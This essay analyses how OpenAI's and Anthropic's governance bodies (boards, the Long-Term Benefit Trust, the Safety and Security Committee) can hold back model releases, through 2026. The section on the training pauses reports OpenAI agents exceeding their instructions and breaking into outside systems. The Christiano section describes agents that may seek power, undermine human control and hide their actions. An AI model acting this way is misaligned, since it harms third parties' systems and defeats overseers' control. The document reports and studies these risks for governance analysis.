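Two weeks after Altman's return, the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita published *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (Tallarita, 2023), which draws five lessons from the episode about companies with a social purpose (summarised in Board Agenda, 2023). He argues that a company serious about such a purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives, which traditional corporate governance does not do. Unusual structures like OpenAI's attempt this, but Tallarita expects them to struggle against the profit motive. A developer needs very large investments, and investors and employees with a financial stake will keep pressing for a return.

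Tallarita calls this tendency "amoral drift", a term he takes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales. He writes that a structure that resists it completely may be possible, but that no corporate planner has yet produced one.

OpenAI's history before the crisis supports him better than the crisis does. The nonprofit needed more than donations, so it took on an investor, which supplied the computing. The staff received a stake in the profits. Each step had a respectable reason, and none required anyone to reject the mission. Yet by 2023 the people the nonprofit depended on would all lose money if it put its mission first.

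Tallarita thinks independence alone would not solve this. Barring directors from holding shares removes a reason to favour profit but gives them no reason to work hard for safety. He suggests outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and incentives tied to the social goal. He also wants directors with more "cognitive distance" from AI developers, who see the risks differently. The old board may have had too little of this distance because it contained so many AI experts, and the business figures who replaced them may also have too little. He also recommends making safety profitable, so that the company's financial interest supports the mission. That would help with failures that drive customers away, but much less with dangers that fall mainly on people who never buy the product.

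He thinks only governments can manage catastrophic risk. If an AI system became uncontrollable, a board that wanted to shut it down would already be too late.

The theory of amoral drift is difficult to refute, because a structure that gives way appears to confirm it and one that holds may still give way later. OpenAI is also only one case, and an unusual one, since its directors did what investors most wanted to prevent. Fried and Reiter also see the opposite danger, that such directors will do too much and defeat their own purpose. The evidence from 2023 shows that financial pressure can reverse a board's decision within days, but not that every board would have yielded.

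### Bad design or bad handling

People who blame the design can point out that the directors controlled little apart from the company itself. Fan and Nguyen's study of AI companies' governance links the friction on the board and the revolt that followed to the pairing of a nonprofit with a for-profit business. Public Citizen concluded that the nonprofit was really the "subordinate partner". A sounder design might have used more than one computing supplier, or given employees less to lose from a dispute. Either change would have made it harder to raise money or recruit staff in 2023, which is presumably why OpenAI had made neither.

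However, the design did work for a day. The directors dismissed a celebrated chief executive without a shareholder vote, and Microsoft could not stop them. They ran into trouble afterwards, and they caused much of it themselves.

The directors had a 52-page document but published only one vague sentence from their review. Meanwhile, according to McCauley's testimony, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup". The directors may have had reasons for silence, such as protecting the executives who had confided in them or avoiding a lawsuit. But hundreds of employees had to decide whether to side with Altman, whom they knew, without any explanation of the board's charge against him.

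The board handled the succession worse. It announced "the utmost confidence" in Murati on Friday and replaced her on Sunday. Toner testified that Murati had wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision before she would serve, and had not understood that her own support would do that. Toner also complained that Murati would not tell her team how much her own concerns had contributed to the dismissal. That may be fair, but the directors could have found out before the vote whether their chosen successor would defend the decision. Sutskever was no better prepared. He spent most of the weekend offline and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire the staff.

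A fuller explanation, a willing successor and a warning to Microsoft might have reduced the number of signatures, but they would not have given OpenAI another supplier or protected the employees' share sale. The board probably lost so quickly because of its mistakes, but it is much less certain that a careful board would have won.

The episode may also have limited bearing on release decisions, because no model was waiting for approval in November 2023. The directors removed Altman, the person most employees wanted to work for, which was bound to provoke more resistance than an eight-week delay to a product. A board that had held back a model, published the test result and left Altman in his job might have kept the support of many of the people who signed the letter.

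OpenAI's directors could in principle have delayed a release, since they had full control of the business. In practice they had no regular part in releases and learned of ChatGPT only after it was public. The power they had ready to use was therefore dismissing the chief executive, which they could hardly do over a single doubtful model. Delaying one model would still bring the same pressures, because a long delay also reduces the company's sales and the value of its employees' shares. But the pressures would be weaker, and the directors could give a specific danger as their reason.

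The dismissal also changed who would make such decisions. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. In 2024 she learned that OpenAI was dissolving her team, which studied the risks of very capable AI, and another that worked on keeping such systems under human control. She left because she saw no comparable work elsewhere in the company.

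## A trust that elects most of the directors: Anthropic

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic. They can voice objections to a release, but their main remedy is to change the directors. Under OpenAI's structure in 2023, by contrast, the directors chose their own successors and answered to nobody else.

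### The design of 2023

Anthropic wrote an early version of the trust into the documents for its first big funding round in 2021. That version was not due to elect a director until 2023, so the company and its lawyers used the time to look for weaknesses and redesign it. When a later funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which only the trust can hold.

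Anthropic argues that ordinary company law pushes directors to put stockholders first, because stockholders can remove and sue them and companies often pay them in shares. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that cover the harm a company might do them, but people who never deal with the company cannot. Anthropic expected AI to cause such people unusually great harm before the law caught up. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh that harm, but this does not make them answerable to the people who would suffer it. Anthropic therefore created the trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder". The trust can elect and remove directors but gains nothing when the shares rise.

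Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain the trust's legal mechanics in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They helped design it as Anthropic's outside lawyers, so their account is a good guide to what the trust was meant to do but not an independent judgement of it. The trust is a purpose trust under Delaware law, and its purpose is the same as the company's. It would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them.

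Anthropic said it started slowly because it thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and because it wanted to correct mistakes in an untried design before the trust had much power. It called the trust an experiment that it was not yet ready to recommend to others.

The trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, as many hospital boards do, although they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year, which Morley and colleagues present as a way for trustees to reassess one another often. It also means that a trustee who annoys colleagues may lose the seat at the next annual vote.

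The trust also has a right to notice of acts that could significantly change the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the company's certificate of incorporation: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the shares. Handing a model over to another organisation is different from letting customers use it, so an ordinary release may not require notice. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. The clearest public example of such a consent right is the narrow exception in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* for comparisons with other developers' models.

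Anthropic deliberately limited the trust's role. It expected the trustees to make sure, for example, that the company's leaders had reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market above everything else. It did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

### Four seats out of seven

In early October 2026, according to loops, common stockholders elected two directors: chief executive Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president. Investors with preferred shares elected Yasmin Razavi of the investment firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since May, when Jay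 Kreps of the software company Confluent resigned.

On a full board, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three if they voted together. If one of the four was missing, a vote could split three to three. The chief executive would then break the tie, provided he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needed only two other directors to win such a vote, and both could be directors the trust had not elected.

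For a release decision, the tie rule matters less than the empty seat. The chief executive can release a model without a board vote, so directors who want to stop a release have to pass a motion against it. Under ordinary voting rules, a three-to-three vote defeats that motion, and the company can release the model whether or not anyone breaks the tie. The casting vote makes a difference when management needs the board's approval, because the chief executive could use it to turn a tie, normally a refusal, into consent.

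The seat was still empty in late October, about three weeks before the listing, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. It is unclear whether the trust filled it before trading began on 19 November. The tie rule may not have survived either, because loops was describing the certificate as Anthropic had amended it in September and expected another amendment immediately before the listing.

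Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 26 October, promises that the trust's directors will be a majority of the "authorized members" of the board. That count includes empty seats, so a vacancy can leave the trust's appointees as only half of the sitting directors without breaking Anthropic's own rules.

Narasimhan's appointment on 14 April 2026 brought the trust's appointees to four, but they outnumbered the other directors for only a few weeks before Kreps left. loops presumes that Kreps resigned over a conflict of interest, and there is no sign that management pushed him out or stopped the trustees from replacing him. But the trustees left his seat empty for more than five months, while Anthropic was completing the plans for its listing, which included a large new block of votes for the founders.

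### Five classes of stock

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the founders were to get extra votes for the first time. The prospectus confirmed this in October and divided Anthropic's common stock into five classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other stockholders | General stockholder matters, with one vote a share; 49.9% of the vote in total | Full |
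| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | General stockholder matters, with 50.1% of the vote | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Election and removal of the trust's directors | None |

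Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' share works. A majority of the founders decides how to vote it. If they cannot form a majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other shares. It disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

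The 50.1 percent decides shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. It does not elect or remove the trust's four directors, and it does not decide releases directly, because stockholders do not vote on them.

The listing did change who fills the other three seats. In 2023 Anthropic created one seat for investors to elect, so that the board would hear their views directly. Now the founders' vote decides all three. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the company raised a record $81.3 billion, but the investors who supplied it cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes.

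Anthropic's structure protects release decisions from outside investors better than OpenAI's did in 2023. It does much less to separate those decisions from fundraising, because Dario Amodei is responsible for both and shares control of the founders' vote. The founders also have a financial interest. Lichtenberg estimates that each holds about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to donate 80 percent of their stakes, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion.

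Amazon and Google hold Class N shares, so they cannot use votes to press for an early launch. But a company can have influence without votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI in 2023. Anthropic has more than one supplier of computing, which should reduce the influence of each. However, its suppliers are also becoming more closely tied to its finances. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance some of Anthropic's payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing.

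Anthropic's cash might also help it withstand a delay. Zinner reports that the company estimates it kept about $117 billion from its public offering and a concurrent private sale. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, most of which it will have to meet from future sales or further fundraising. The company can easily afford an eight-week delay, but a long halt to new models would be much harder to pay for.

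### The seat that employees can decide

The prospectus also put a check on the trust. According to 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. The board's nominating committee can refuse the trust's choice for this seat, or that director's removal when the trust does not allege misconduct. If it refuses either, Anthropic's employees vote on the decision, presumably through their Class E stock.

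One seat out of seven matters because the trust's majority is exactly one seat. Suppose the trustees conclude that the board is too willing to approve risky releases and decide to replace all four of their directors. They can change three. If the committee objects to the fourth change and the employees agree with the committee, the director whom the trustees tried to remove has the deciding vote between the trust's three new directors and the three whom the founders elected.

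Daniela Amodei, an Anthropic executive, sits on the nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. The committee can contest the trust's choice of director. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board.

Mowshowitz concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The rule on the designated seat does not give them quite that much power, since it leaves the other three seats to the trust. But without the fourth seat the trust does not control a majority of the board, so in a serious dispute the result could be much the same. Stockholders can separately override the trust by a very large majority.

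There is a reasonable case for asking the employees to vote. OpenAI's directors found out what their staff thought only after dismissing Sam Altman. A formal vote would let the trustees make their argument first and might settle the matter without a walkout. Many of Anthropic's employees may also have joined because of its stated concern for safety. But employees who own shares have a financial interest in the next launch, and the trustees own no shares, which was supposed to keep that interest out of the choice of directors.

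When the founders' share ends, the board will split into three groups of similar size with three-year terms. This is an old defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at one annual meeting. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run Anthropic until enough of them have left, and the trust to run it after that.

### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust elected both, and neither works for the company. Hastings, whom the trust also chose, is the lead independent director.

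The committee gives directors a regular place to discuss a model's risks before a dispute arises, which OpenAI's board lacked in 2023. But it has only two members, who can deadlock, and both have spent their careers outside AI. Narasimhan's experience is still relevant, because a drug company must test its products for harm and may have to abandon one after spending heavily on it. Liddell has run the finances of very large companies and was a White House deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term, as Anthropic said when he joined the board in February 2026.

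KSL's report does not mention any power for the committee to hold back a model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that the filing shows who can pause a release, and that investors should test whether this authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. That is the right test for this committee, because its members are also directors who must answer for the company's results.

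### The trustees

Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, is the only one of the five original trustees who still serves. He runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. The others were Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND; Kanika Bahl, who ran the charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of the charity Effective Ventures US; and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center. Christiano was the only one of the five whose main work was research on keeping AI systems under human control.

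By late October 2026 Shah had three fellow trustees, and one seat was empty. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014, joined the trust in July, and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise, but none of these four made a career in it. Stubbs comes closest. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he uses AI tools in his research every day, has written about whether AI-assisted results can be reproduced, and belongs to a group of scientists who advise the US government on defence. This experience is useful but is not the same as knowing how to judge whether a model has hidden a dangerous ability from its testers.

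Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. One answer is that the trustees choose directors rather than assess test results, so they need to be good judges of people and institutions. Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, should know what it is like to make an unpopular decision while powerful people object.

That answer would be more convincing if the trustees had chosen directors who were experts in AI safety. Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan are all business executives from other industries. So neither the trustees nor the directors they elected can check a difficult safety argument from their own professional knowledge. They have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts.

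The trust has also been slow. Anthropic expected it to elect its first director in 2023. Kreps, who held that seat, had served about two years when he resigned in May 2026, so he must have joined around spring 2024. Hastings followed in 2025, and Liddell and Narasimhan in 2026. Directors elected by the trust did become a majority within four years, as Anthropic had promised, but only briefly before Kreps's seat became vacant.

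The trust also had trouble filling its own seats. From August until Stubbs arrived in October, it had three trustees for five places. If they decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen most of the board of a company that investors valued at $965 billion in May. The trustees may have been choosing carefully, since few people have the right experience, no financial interest in AI and enough time. But a body that takes months to fill a seat will struggle to use its appointments to affect a model due out in weeks.

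One of the empty seats had belonged to Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, who left the trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* that the company was then in disputes with the Pentagon and over export controls. According to Anthropic, Shah had welcomed Cuéllar to the trust for his background in "law, governance, and international affairs". The same experience was obviously useful to the company.

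There is no evidence that Cuéllar was lenient with management while he was a trustee. But any trustee who might later want a well-paid job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the executives who would offer it. Anthropic describes the trustees as independent of management and investors because they hold no equity. A ban on shares does not remove the incentive to please a future employer. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the trust and joining the company would do more to reduce it, though it would put off some good candidates.

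### Choosing directors and deciding releases

The designers' case for the trust holds even if the trustees never stop a particular model. Directors who know that trustees without shares in the company decide whether they stay on the board may ask harder questions about safety, and executives who expect those questions may delay a doubtful release themselves. The trust would then be working well, though outsiders would not see its effect. The trust also avoids a weakness of the advisory boards at Google and Axon, because management cannot simply close it when it becomes inconvenient.

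However, an ineffective trust would look much the same from outside. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything the company's stockholders disliked, and that the trust's detailed terms were secret. The trust has now elected four directors, and outside stockholders have much less power than they did, which answers part of his argument. But the trust agreement was still unpublished in October 2026, when loops called on Anthropic to release it along with a separate voting agreement that might limit whom the trust can appoint.

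The trustees have not publicly disagreed with management, including in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development. They may have agreed with that decision, or objected in private and won changes that nobody announced. They may also have had little influence, since their appointees did not yet hold a board majority.

The trustees reportedly also advised Anthropic on limiting the release of Mythos, one of its most capable models. That would be their closest known involvement in a release decision, and it suggests that management consults them on important launches, but they did not make the final decision. The advice would be strong evidence of influence only if Anthropic had otherwise planned a wider release, and it is not publicly known whether it had.

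Some experts interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) think Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come if the public benefit becomes costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong owner, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to stockholders. Public benefit corporations try to avoid putting directors in that position.

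The trust could respond to a takeover of this kind much more effectively than to a dispute over a model. It would have a right to advance notice if most of the shares were changing hands, and large deals usually take months, so the trustees would have time to talk to their directors or replace some of them. The directors would also normally have to vote on a merger. A model release needs no board vote, and it may happen before the trustees have agreed on a candidate for an empty seat.

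## A board committee that can hold back a release: OpenAI since 2024

Anthropic's trustees can affect a release mainly by changing the company's directors. At OpenAI, a committee of directors called the Safety and Security Committee has had the authority to delay a launch since September 2024. It can do this without dismissing anyone, which the board of 2023 had no regular way to do. The committee had much less power when it started, and Sam Altman was then one of its members.

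### From advice to a power of delay

OpenAI formed the committee in May 2024, soon after it began training its next major model (OpenAI, 2024). Board chair Bret Taylor led it. The other members were Altman, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety and security practices, and it could only make recommendations to the full board. Altman was helping to advise the board on work he ran.

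Altman and Taylor left the committee in September. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it became an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests for each major release, and it would receive reports on how models behaved after release. The committee also gained "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed".

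OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board", which left unclear whether the committee could delay a launch that the other directors wanted. Altman had rejoined the board in March, so he would still have a vote if the question went to the full board.

By then the committee had reviewed its first model, o1. It looked at the safety test results and the criteria OpenAI had used to judge whether o1 was fit for launch. OpenAI did not report that the review changed anything.

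At the time, heise online's article *OpenAI founds independent body* questioned how the committee could be independent when all its members were OpenAI directors. It pointed to Meta's Oversight Board, whose members hold no other position at Meta. The objection is fair, but there is also a fair reason to use directors, who have legal authority over the company and a right to know what it is doing. Google, by contrast, could close its council of outsiders after nine days.

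### The restructuring of October 2025

In 2024, OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, pressed it to change course. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, spent a year reviewing the restructuring and hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser. She then agreed not to object, on conditions listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI made largely the same commitments in a signed memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025).

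OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation and kept it under the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation owns around one-quarter of the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported, but its control comes from a special class of shares, Class N, which gives its board the sole power to appoint the company's directors and a power to remove them. The Foundation keeps this control as long as it holds the shares, and only its board can decide to give them up.

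The company also needs the Foundation's written consent for several acts that could weaken this control, including changing the company's mission, selling the company or its main assets, and creating new shares with the right to vote on directors. Releasing a model is not one of them, but OpenAI addressed releases in its commitments about the committee.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | What this leaves open |
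|---|---|---|
| Position | The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. | Its members may sit on both boards, except the chair. |
| Safeguards | It can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even for a model within the risk thresholds. | Whether it can stop a training run. |
| Approval | A contract gives it an "effective approval right" over company actions on safety and security. | What the contract covers, since OpenAI has not published it. |
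| Chair | The chair stays off the company's board but may attend all its meetings, and receives everything its directors receive on safety. | The chair has no vote there, and may not hear what the directors do not hear. |
| Investors | On safety and security, the company's directors and the committee consider only the mission. | Who decides that a matter concerns safety and security. |

The rule on investors is the most unusual of these commitments. When OpenAI's directors deal with safety and security, they "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". If an eight-week delay would cost the company $800 million in sales, they would have to ignore the effect on the share price.

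The rule still permits financial arguments that concern the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director could argue in good faith that OpenAI needs the revenue to build safe AI, or that a delay would help a more careless rival. The rule also covers only the company's board and the committee, not the executives who make the release decision in the first place.

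### Delay, halt or approve

In 2024 OpenAI said the committee could delay a release. Under the 2025 memorandum, the committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", and Jennings used the same words. OpenAI agreed that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, which implies that OpenAI believed the committee could already halt a release before the restructuring.

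A delay lasts until someone decides that the concerns have been resolved. The committee can order a halt without specifying a fix in advance, but neither attorney general's text describes a permanent ban, and the company could presumably return with a changed model. Outsiders might not be able to tell a halt from a delay for the first few months.

It probably matters more that the committee can act "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release", as the Delaware Department of Justice put it. Even if executives show that a model passed its tests, the committee could hold it back because of a danger that the *Preparedness Framework* does not list, or because its members distrust the tests.

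The approval right could be stronger still. If it is a true consent right, a release cannot go ahead until the committee approves it, whereas under OpenAI's April 2025 framework a release can go ahead if the committee does not respond.

The memorandum does not settle which of these applies. It calls for an approval right "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization", so the strength of that right depends on the unpublished contract and on what the committee was already doing before October 2025. Not For Private Gain have asked OpenAI to publish the contract language and the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority. They have also asked what OpenAI counts as a safety and security matter, and whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

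### Two formal delays

The best public account of how the committee works is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that many other times its members had delayed a model by asking for information or more data before their final review. He said there had been no pushback.

The committee has therefore delayed releases, but it is not publicly known to have stopped a model for good. Outsiders do not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Kolter testified about his own committee in a trial where OpenAI was the defendant, so he had some reason to make it sound effective. But he was under oath, and OpenAI's internal records could have disproved a false account.

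His remark about the requests for data is better evidence of the committee's power than the two formal delays are. If a question from the committee holds up a launch, the company must be waiting for the committee to respond. That looks much more like a consent right than the procedure in the 2025 framework does.

It is harder to tell why executives have not pushed back. They may have accepted that the committee makes the final decision, the delays may have been too short to matter much, or the committee may not have held back a launch they badly wanted.

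### Astra before the committee

The company's leaders consider the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and then brief the committee. The committee can accept the case for release, ask for more evidence, require further safeguards or hold the model back.

GPT-6 Astra was the hardest release OpenAI is known to have put through this procedure. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It promised more testing before any release, slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, OpenAI still called the evidence preliminary in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

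OpenAI released the model in the week before 10 September, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026). That was about four weeks after the first public warning. The same article states that Kolter's committee has the final say on releases of new models, including Astra, but does not describe how the committee used that authority. The public does not know when the members received the test results, what they asked for, how long they deliberated or whether anyone objected.

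They also had no published standard to apply. The April 2025 framework left the safeguards for Critical models to a later update, and Not For Private Gain noted that OpenAI rated Astra Critical before publishing that update. The company instead chose measures for this model, which the critics call improvisation. These included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

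OpenAI could reasonably reply that nobody can write complete safeguards for a new danger before engineers have seen the model. But the committee then depends on the company's staff for both the test results and advice on what result would be good enough. Four weeks is a short time for part-time directors to form their own opinion on either.

In 2024 OpenAI promised an integrated safety framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", which the committee would approve. Approving the criteria would let the committee influence every later release, including the many it has no time to examine closely. However, the 2025 framework left the company's leadership to decide on changes to it.

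### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents repeatedly went beyond what people had asked them to do and in some cases broke into other organisations' computer systems. OpenAI paused training twice in response.

eWeek reported that in August OpenAI halted its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company said the pause was meant to ensure the technology's safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the pause.

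In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models. According to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, and that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. OpenAI later said the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, although the Associated Press reported that the company decided on it on 25 September.

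OpenAI announced both pauses as its own decisions. It is not publicly known whether the committee asked for them, approved them or heard of them beforehand. OpenAI did say the committee would oversee its investigation of the Hugging Face breach.

If the executives chose the pauses themselves, that counts in their favour, because the pauses interrupted OpenAI's most important training while the company was reportedly preparing for a stock market listing. But such pauses are weak evidence about the executives' overseers, since the executives could also decide when it was safe to resume.

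The committee's authority over training is less certain than over releases. OpenAI agreed that the committee oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and a halt to training could well count as a safety measure it may require. But the only example in the agreement is a halted release, and nobody has published a case of the committee stopping a training run.

During the September pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If a run could not continue until the committee had accepted the safety case, the committee would have a consent right over training as well. OpenAI called safety cases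 an aspiration and was still working on a framework for them.

### Safety staff under research leaders

The committee's members work part-time and judge models largely from what OpenAI's staff tell them. In July 2026 the company changed who those staff report to. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) relays a Wired report that OpenAI had merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. The merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

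The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team and had described the change as streamlining before a listing. OpenAI denied the story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, objected that no single team now "holds the whole picture".

For the committee, this objection matters more than whether the team still exists in name, because committee members need someone to explain a model's combined dangers. Jain has an overview as head of safety, but the safety teams now report to Glaese, who is also responsible for research.

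There is a good argument for having safety staff work beside researchers. They can notice a problem while a model is still in training, and researchers are more likely to listen to colleagues than to a separate department. OpenAI gave a similar reason in the September 2024 announcement that made the committee independent, saying it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams "to strengthen collaboration". The disadvantage is that a manager who wants a model finished may also influence what the directors are told about its risks. Neither report shows that this has happened.

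The committee could reduce its dependence by hiring its own people. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has any dedicated staff. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the company must supply the Foundation with the personnel and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if they disagree. On paper, the board could therefore give the committee a technical staff at any time.

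### Paul Christiano's appointment

On 9 September 2026, within days of Astra's release, Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in 2021 and was later one of Anthropic's first trustees.

Christiano (2026) wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* that he saw a meaningful risk of people catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, but stressed that these were subjective beliefs and not the output of a precise model. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined the board because he believed OpenAI could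 reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

Christiano's argument starts with AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI had predicted that its models might be able to fully automate such research within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. After that, each improved model would be better at developing the next. He thinks six months of this could bring more progress in algorithms than the previous decade did. Developers also train their agents to get as much reward as they can, which may lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they have done. Christiano considers the recent incidents evidence that this danger is not just theoretical.

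Christiano wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took the danger. His appointment adds expertise, since Kolter had been the only specialist in AI research among the committee's four members in 2024. Christiano has spent much of his career on the problem that worries him, and can question a safety argument without waiting for the company's staff to explain it.

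However, the danger he describes could arise inside OpenAI, while agents are training or doing research, before anyone proposes a release. Halting a release would then be too late to prevent it. His influence will depend a good deal on how far the committee's authority extends to training and the company's own use of its models.

He also asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee does not yet meet that standard, because its only known actions are two delays that outsiders cannot identify. As of 10 September, Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents, and OpenAI had not answered press questions about his position, according to 凤凰网. He may have good reason to be discreet, since staff might tell him less if they expected to read it in the news. But his silence leaves outsiders unable to tell whether the committee is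 active.

### Two boards with nearly the same members

Altman has no vote on the committee, which makes it independent of him in one important way. The rule on investors legally protects members who ignore stockholders. Members are much less independent of the company itself.

Not For Private Gain pointed out that, before Christiano arrived, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman sat on both. The Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors was therefore largely a power its board members held over themselves. Kolter's colleagues on the committee had to oversee a company they also helped direct.

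The law treats the two roles alike on safety matters, because only the mission counts in either. The practical difficulty is that a company director hears about sales forecasts, fundraising and the planned listing, and cannot forget them when the committee meets. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

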